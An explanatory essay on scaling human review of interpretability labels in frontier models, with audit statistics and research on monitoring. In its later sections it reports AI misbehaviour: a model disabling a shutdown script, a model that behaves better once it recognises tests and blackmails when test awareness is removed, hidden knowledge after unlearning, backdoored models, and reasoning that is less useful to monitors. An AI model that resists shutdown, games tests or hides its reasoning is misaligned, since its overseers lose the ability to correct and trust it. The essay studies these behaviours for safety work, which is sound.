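AI labs often release new versions of a model, so they would save a lot of work if labels could carry over from one version to the next. Suppose a lab has checked labels for 30 million features, and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) changes 5 percent of the features. At one minute each, reviewing only the changed features would take 25,000 hours, or 12.5 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. Reviewing all 30 million would take 250 person-years.

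How well this works depends on how closely the two models are related. A fine-tuned model starts with the original's weights, so neuron 500 in one is the natural counterpart of neuron 500 in the other. A lab can run both models on the same texts, carry a label forward when the two neurons respond almost identically, and send the remaining labels to a reviewer. Two models that started from different random weights don't share this numbering, so the lab has to match their neurons by activity, much as fly researchers match neurons by shape and connections.

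Dictionary features are harder to carry over than neurons because the dictionary itself can change from one training run to the next. Researchers can measure the overlap between two sets of directions by finding the closest match for each direction and averaging the results:

overlap = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(**u**ᵢ, **r**ⱼ)

Here **u**ᵢ is a direction in the first set and **r**ⱼ is one in the second, and identical sets score 1. Korznikov and colleagues used this score to compare dictionaries with the known neurons of their sparse model. A transcoder's output directions scored 0.709 and a sparse autoencoder's scored 0.465. Random directions would score roughly 0.24 in a space of that size, so both dictionaries matched the neurons better than chance, but neither recovered them exactly.

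This was a favorable test because both dictionaries had the right number of features and the right number active at once. In an ordinary model, nobody knows either number. If two transcoders each matched the true directions at 0.709 and their errors were unrelated, they would match each other at only about 0.5 (0.709²). A weak match between two models' features can therefore result from errors in the dictionaries, even if the models represent the same concepts.

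A crosscoder avoids matching two separate dictionaries by learning one dictionary for both models. It reads the activations of both on the same text and gives each feature a single strength fᵢ, but a separate direction in each model:

**x** (original) ≈ f₁·**a**₁ + f₂·**a**₂ + …

**x** (fine-tuned) ≈ f₁·**b**₁ + f₂·**b**₂ + …

If **a**ᵢ and **b**ᵢ have similar lengths, both models use the feature, and one label can serve for both. If **a**ᵢ is close to zero, the feature seems to be new in the fine-tuned model, and a person should look at it first. This can reduce millions of features to a short list for a lab that wants to know what fine-tuning changed.

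However, the list can include false discoveries because a crosscoder's training usually penalizes the size of each feature's contribution. Suppose a concept contributes 0.2 to the original model's activations and 1 to the fine-tuned model's. If training minimizes the squared error plus 0.5 times the size of the contribution, the best learned size is the true size minus 0.25, or zero if that would be negative. The crosscoder then learns 0 for the original and 0.75 for the fine-tuned model, so a concept the original model already had looks new. Fitting the two contributions again without the penalty would recover the 0.2.

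Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses a feature without changing when the feature is active. A feature for requests about weapons might respond to the same texts before and after fine-tuning but lead to a refusal in only one of the two models. Its label would still correctly describe when it is active, but an old explanation of the circuit would be wrong. Labs therefore need to repeat the interventions that support their explanation of an important circuit, even if all its feature labels still apply.

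Copied mistakes are harder to notice than new ones, because the same label on several models looks like independent confirmation. If 95 percent of the original labels are right and each transfer preserves a correct label 98 percent of the time, only 0.95 × 0.98⁵, or about 86 percent, are right after five transfers. Reviewers who look only at features that changed would miss an original mistake on a feature that stayed the same. The "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M could have kept its misleading name through any number of versions this way.

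Labs can record whether someone checked a feature label on the current model or only on an earlier one, much as the BANC fly project records which cell types people reviewed and which an algorithm assigned. They can also treat an old label as a prediction, as the FlyWire researchers did, and have software test it on new texts in the new model. The test must include weak activations and effects on the output, or a label that was too narrow in the first model will pass again in the second. Korznikov and colleagues have published 35 small models with snapshots from every tenth of their training, which other researchers could use to measure how long a label stays correct.

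## Assigning human review in a frontier model

A lab can reuse feature labels on later models only if somebody has checked them on an earlier model. There are too many features for people to check each one, so the lab has to choose which decisions software makes alone and which people review. It also needs a way to estimate how many of the unreviewed decisions are wrong.

### How long a full review would take

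Reviewing the 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku at one minute each would take 250 person-years. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives a similar number of features for Claude 3 Sonnet, another model from Anthropic, which Amodei runs. One minute is too short to catch a narrow or incomplete label, because the reviewer also has to read texts where the feature is only weakly active and check how the feature affects the output.

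Reviewing the same features for five minutes each would take 2.5 million hours, or 1,250 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. The male fly map took 44 person-years. To finish in six months, before a new version replaced the model, the lab would need 2,500 full-time reviewers.

The total depends heavily on what people check. The table uses 2,000 hours per person-year, and all the times per item are assumptions.

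| What people check | Number | Time for each | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides of a million neurons | 2 million | 5 minutes | 83 |
| Features in a large dictionary | 30 million | 5 minutes | 1,250 |
| 100 connections for each of those features | 3 billion | 10 seconds | 4,170 |
| Circuits | 1 million | 12 hours | 6,000 |
| Features in a complete dictionary | 1 billion | 5 minutes | 41,700 |

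The last two item counts come from Amodei, who expects a model to have millions of circuits and thinks even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. The 12 hours per circuit is the earlier estimate for one successful attribution graph, including time spent on failed attempts. The first row follows Cammarata in treating a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units. Switching to neurons would make the job much smaller, but it would still take almost twice as long as the male fly map, without checking any connections.

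### Making human work grow slowly

Some interpretability researchers have proposed a goal for this problem. As networks grow, the human work needed to explain them should grow more slowly than any power of their size. If a network has n parts and people spend L(n) hours explaining it, the goal is that

L(n) / n^ε → 0 for every ε > 0, however small.

Suppose a lab needs 10 person-years to review a model with 30 million features, and a later model has 1,000 times as many.

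| How human work grows | Person-years for the larger model | Meets the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 10,000 | No |
| With the square root of n | 316 | No |
| With the logarithm of n | 14 | Yes |
| Not at all | 10 | Yes |

Others would rather automate the work completely, because software can run more rounds of experiments when it doesn't have to wait for people. The slower-growth goal is easier to reach and leaves people to make the decisions where their judgment helps most.

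Random audits already meet this goal, because the number of checks needed for a given margin of error hardly depends on the size of the model. But if software flags a fixed share of features for review, the hours grow with the model. At one flag per thousand features and five minutes per review, people need 2,500 hours for a model with 30 million features and about 83,000 hours for one with a billion. To keep the hours constant, the lab has to flag a smaller share of features as its models grow, and more errors will go unreviewed unless the software also becomes more reliable.

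Connectomics hasn't reached this goal either. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly brain FlyWire mapped. If PATHFINDER's full projected gain held, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 1,190 to 3,570 person-years, or 36 to 108 times the 33 person-years FlyWire took. Human effort would then grow as roughly the 0.6 to 0.75 power of the number of neurons. Even this projection assumes much better software for the mouse than the FlyWire team had for the fly.

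### A division of work in five steps

Connectomics labs have tested most of the steps below on brain maps, but how well the steps would work on a language model is partly a matter of inference.

| Step | In a language model | Tested in connectomics | Still an inference for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic proposals | Software labels features and suggests circuits | Software drafts whole brain maps | Scores can identify the reliable explanations |
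| Automatic acceptance | The lab accepts proposals above a score that people have audited | AutoProof's joins and NEURD's cuts | The lab can tell which mistakes are harmless |
| Ordered review | People see uncertain and important proposals first | Ordering by synapse count, and selection by score | The lab can measure importance in advance |
| Open investigation | Experts study cases that don't fit a simple question | Orphan linking and searches for missed errors | A small number of experts is enough |
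| Retraining | Corrections become training data | Training on past decisions | Repeated retraining keeps reducing the work |

Software proposes a label for every feature, scores each label on new texts, and suggests circuits for the behaviors the lab cares about. It should also save the evidence for each proposal so that a reviewer doesn't have to repeat the search.

To decide which proposals to accept automatically, people check a random sample from each range of scores, and the lab accepts the ranges where the error rate is low enough. AutoProof's team could tolerate an expected error rate just under 3 percent because the fragments were small. A label has no comparable size, but the lab can limit how people use it. An analyst can use an unchecked label to search for interesting features, since a wrong one wastes only a few minutes. Somebody should test the label before anyone uses it as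 evidence that a model is safe to release.

**Ordered review.** The lab should spend its reviewers' time where it prevents the most harm. A simple rule is

priority = chance of an error × harm if it is wrong / minutes needed to check it

As a rough measure of harm, suppose the lab counts how many circuit explanations rely on a label.

| Label | Chance that it is wrong | Explanations that rely on it | Minutes to check | Priority |
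|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2 | 5 | 0.12 |
| B | 5% | 200 | 5 | 2.00 |
| C | 50% | 10 | 30 | 0.17 |

Label B should come first, although it is the least likely to be wrong. Connectomics labs use both considerations, but usually at different stages, with uncertainty guiding focused merging and synapse count guiding orphan linking.

A proofreader can see a fragment's synapse count before reviewing it, but a feature's importance is harder to judge in advance. A feature that is active on only a few prompts may appear in almost no explanations, yet it could determine whether the model hides something on one of those prompts. If the review queue were ordered by average influence, this feature would be near the end. The lab therefore needs to give higher priority to features related to some subjects, such as deception, even when their measured influence is small.

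Experts take open investigations, where nobody knows the right question yet. These include a behavior that the current explanation can't account for, a graph dominated by error nodes, and two experiments with conflicting results. Experts should also be free to follow an odd result that the software ranked low.

Huang and colleagues propose retraining AutoProof repeatedly as new human decisions come in, but their published results don't include a test of this loop. A lab that tries this should keep its audit samples out of the training data, because a system may do better on cases it has already seen. Reviewed cases are also unusually difficult, so their error rate is higher than in the rest of the model.

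A lab with ten person-years, or 20,000 hours, might divide them like this:

| Work | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Careful random audits | 2,000 checks at 30 minutes | 1,000 |
| Ordered review | 60,000 features at 5 minutes | 5,000 |
| Expert explanations of circuits | 1,000 at 12 hours | 12,000 |
| Second opinions and training of reviewers | | 2,000 |

Reviewers would see only 0.2 percent of 30 million features under this plan, so the lab would rely on audits for most of what it knows about the rest.

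### What a random audit can measure

Suppose people check n randomly chosen labels and find that a share p is wrong. For a reasonably large sample, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

With 2,000 checks and an error rate of 3 percent, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000), or about 0.75 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 2.25 and 3.75 percent. For 30 million labels, that is between 675,000 and 1.1 million mistakes. At five minutes per check, the audit takes 167 hours, about a month's work for one person. The same number of checks would give the same precision for a model with a billion features.

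Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. Dividing the sample into groups also widens the margin for each group. If the lab splits its 2,000 checks equally among four ranges of scores, each range gets 500, and the margin for a range with a 3 percent error rate grows to 1.5 points. Dividing the sample is often worthwhile anyway, because an overall average can hide a range where many labels are wrong.

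If the reviewers find no mistakes at all, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is misleading. The lab can instead ask how high the true error rate could be while still giving a clean sample 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 2,000 labels, the error rate is at most about 0.15 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so up to 45,000 of the 30 million labels could still be wrong.

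These formulas assume that the reviewers are always right. Suppose 1 percent of labels are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong ones but also reject 2 percent of the correct ones. They will report an error rate of

0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.8 percent

That is almost three times the true rate, and a larger sample would only measure the wrong number more precisely. The lab can measure its reviewers' own error rates by mixing in labels with known answers. With those two rates, it can correct the result:

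true rate = (reported rate − false rejection rate) / (catch rate − false rejection rate)

Here that gives (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 1 percent.

Choosing the acceptance cutoff adds a smaller bias. If the lab tries several cutoffs on one sample and keeps the one that looks best, part of that cutoff's apparent accuracy will be luck. A fresh sample from above the chosen cutoff gives a fairer estimate of accuracy. The lab should also repeat the audit when the model or the labeling software changes.

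### Searching for rare features

A low average error rate doesn't help much if the feature that matters is very rare. Suppose one feature in a million matters for safety. The chance that 2,000 random checks include at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)²'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2 percent

Larger samples help slowly.

| Random checks | Hours at 5 minutes each | Upper limit on the error rate if no label is wrong | Chance of including a one-in-a-million feature |
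|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 2,000 | 167 | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 2,500 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 3 million | 250,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

The last row would take 125 person-years, and the reviewer would still have to recognize the feature as important.

A targeted search uses what people already know about a problem. Suppose 30 of a model's 30 million features matter, and software selects 3,000 candidates that include 20 of them. At five minutes per candidate, people can check them all in 250 hours, or 12.5 hours per important feature found. With random checks, finding each important feature would take about 83,000 hours.

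A lab can choose candidates by comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. In their work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the two versions. They studied models with backdoors, which behave differently when a hidden trigger appears, and models in which narrow training had caused much broader misbehavior. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors. A lab can also work backward from something a model did, or search the automatic labels for subjects such as deception. Searching by label fails when the label is wrong, which is a good reason to use more than one kind of search.

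The lab in the example wouldn't know that its search had missed 10 of the 30 features. Researchers can measure how much a search misses by planting behaviors in a model and asking people who don't know what was planted to look for them. Amodei describes an exercise in which a "red team" introduced a problem into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. Several blue teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

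The number of planted behaviors limits how precisely such tests can measure a team's success rate. A team that finds 18 of 20 has a success rate of 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 68 to 99 percent. Even a team that finds all 20 could be missing up to 14 percent of similar behaviors.

The planted behaviors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend hidden-goal tests to measure progress but warn that models built for such research are artificial enough to have odd features that don't generalize. Their example is a lie detector that catches only explicit statements like "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Labs can make the tests harder by planting behaviors in several different ways and keeping some methods secret from the people who develop the search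 tools.

### When the explainer and the checker share a mistake

Having a second AI model check the first one's labels is cheap, but the result depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Let e be the share of labels that are wrong, s the share of those mistakes that every checker also makes, and m the chance that a checker misses any other mistake. After k automatic reviews, the share of labels that are wrong and still pass is

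e × [s + (1 − s) × mᵏ]

Suppose 5 percent of labels are wrong and a checker misses 10 percent of ordinary mistakes.

| Automatic reviews | Wrong labels that pass if no mistakes are shared | Wrong labels that pass if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 2.53% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 2.50% |

When reviewers share half their mistakes, the second and third reviews barely help. About 750,000 of 30 million labels would still be wrong after three reviewers had approved each one.

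Models can make the same mistake because they were trained similarly or because they are given the same incomplete evidence. For example, a second model given only the texts that activate Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron would probably approve the description that leaves out "John". Tigges and colleagues test descriptions by detection, by simulation, and by writing new inputs for a neuron. These tests can expose different faults, but a description can predict a neuron's activity well and still omit the neuron's effect on the output.

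Measuring tools can also miss things. Cammarata describes a tool that marked some activity of the Titanic neuron as unrelated to its main function. The neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it checked only earlier words. Two reviewers who relied on that tool would probably have agreed on the wrong answer.

Natural language autoencoders show a related problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn an activation into a written description and another to reconstruct the activation from that description:

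activation **x** → written description → reconstructed activation **x̂**

Both models start as copies of the model under study, and they train together to make the reconstruction **x̂** close to **x**. This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. The two models could therefore come to use a phrase in a way that people would misread, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that a description is true as a person would read it.

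In the researchers' tests, the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they helped reveal cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods. On a benchmark where agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the descriptions did better than agents without them. The benchmark result is stronger evidence because the researchers knew what was wrong with the model.

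Human spot checks can show whether mistakes shared by automatic reviews are a serious problem. Suppose people carefully check 2,000 labels that have passed three automatic reviews. They should expect to find about 0.1 wrong labels if the reviews share no mistakes, and about 50 if half the mistakes are shared. A few hundred checks would usually be enough to detect a difference this large.

Human reviewers need different evidence from what the software used. A reviewer who sees only the original label and its best examples may repeat the software's mistake. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, at first misread an addition feature when working from example texts. It would be better to show the reviewer examples that activate the feature weakly, along with the feature's effects on the output, then ask for an independent description before revealing the automatic label. This takes longer, so it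 suits audit samples better than the main queue.

An experiment can provide that different evidence, even when a model runs it. If a label implies that a neuron promotes "John", software can switch the neuron off and measure whether "John" becomes less likely. Smith and colleagues no longer think methods using a model's internals are inherently more rigorous than those using only its prompts and outputs. Either kind can mislead, so they recommend trying to disprove each explanation and combining evidence from several sources.

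They also prefer checks that measure behavior. For example, researchers can steer the model with a direction made from test-related prompts and measure whether it blackmails someone more or less often. A change in that rate is stronger evidence of test awareness than a feature that affects the output and has a label mentioning tests, because the behavioral result doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a feature.

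### Full understanding or chosen safety questions

Interpretability researchers disagree about what this checking should achieve. Some have the ambitious aim of understanding a model's whole mechanism, while others take a more pragmatic view and accept a partial explanation if it reliably answers particular safety questions.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay is optimistic about the ambitious aim. It argues that researchers can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that they should study how neurons and circuits relate, using agents to run experiments at large scale. If this is right, the poor reconstructions of sparse autoencoders are a weakness of the autoencoders and are weak evidence of whether the original model can be understood.

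Supporters of this aim argue that different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, so a model that shares its developers' goals may be hard to distinguish from one that is only pretending to. Looking inside the model could tell them apart. Supporters also argue that explaining why a safety method works may help researchers predict whether it will work on future models.

Shone and Dunlap found a practical example of hidden differences in models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test of only the models' answers could have missed this.

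Smith and colleagues think that complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach. They point to the activity that dictionaries fail to reconstruct, to backup components that make experiments hard to interpret, and to the growing complexity of agents that use tools over many steps. They think ambitious research should continue, but that it should have to show its value on useful tasks like any other method. They don't consider lower reconstruction error enough, because nobody knows how low it needs to be.

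Their main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

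People could evaluate this result without checking millions of labels, but they had to check whether the change in behavior came from reduced test awareness or from a side effect of the intervention. This was hard because several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so people couldn't tell from its words alone whether an intervention had worked.

The simplest method is sometimes enough to explain a model's behavior. Smith and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down while it was solving a series of math problems. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

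This method works only if the written reasoning reveals what matters. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey gives this as one reason the Anthropic team now puts more effort into monitoring activations directly. Another is the need to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by models on people and systems.

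The two aims lead to different kinds of review.

| | Understanding the whole model | Answering chosen safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| What people check | A random sample of features, connections and circuits | The claims that a decision depends on |
| What needs most attention | Units without a good explanation, and weak activity | Other explanations for the same behavior |
| A useful test | Whether the model still works when explanations replace its parts | Whether a planned change alters the behavior as predicted |
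| When to stop | When audits across the model meet a target | When the evidence supports a decision, or time runs out |
| Main risk | Spending most of the time on parts that don't matter for safety | Never asking about the most dangerous behavior |

Parts of the ambitious kind of review could be manageable. A model with a million neurons has two million units by Cammarata's count. If 2 to 4 percent of these have no explanation yet, spending five minutes on each would take 1.7 to 3.3 person-years. Explaining them might take much longer, and would still not show how all the units work together. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp, and that nobody has shown its reasoning consists of steps people can understand.

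The pragmatic aim has critics too. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that ambitious research is slow, uncertain and hard to justify when safety work is urgent, but objects to judging tools by whether they improve a chosen metric. Smith and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and advise researchers to ask regularly how a test might differ from the real goal, and to change the test when it no longer tracks that goal.

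For a current frontier model, most human hours are better spent on pragmatic review. Random audits can't rule out rare dangers, and labs have already used partial explanations to correct misleading safety tests. But an automatic map of the whole model is useful for suggesting questions. Smith and colleagues found sparse autoencoders good at revealing unexpected things, though other methods usually worked better once the researchers knew what to look for. A lab could therefore let software map the whole model, reserve a fixed share of expert time for surprising results, and accept that most of the map will remain unchecked.

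Labs could also compare the two approaches directly by giving two teams the same models with planted behaviors and the same number of hours, but letting only one team use a full map with automatic labels. If the team with the map found more of the behaviors, labs would have a reason to spend more human time improving the map. The test would be fairest if it included behaviors that neither team had thought to look for.
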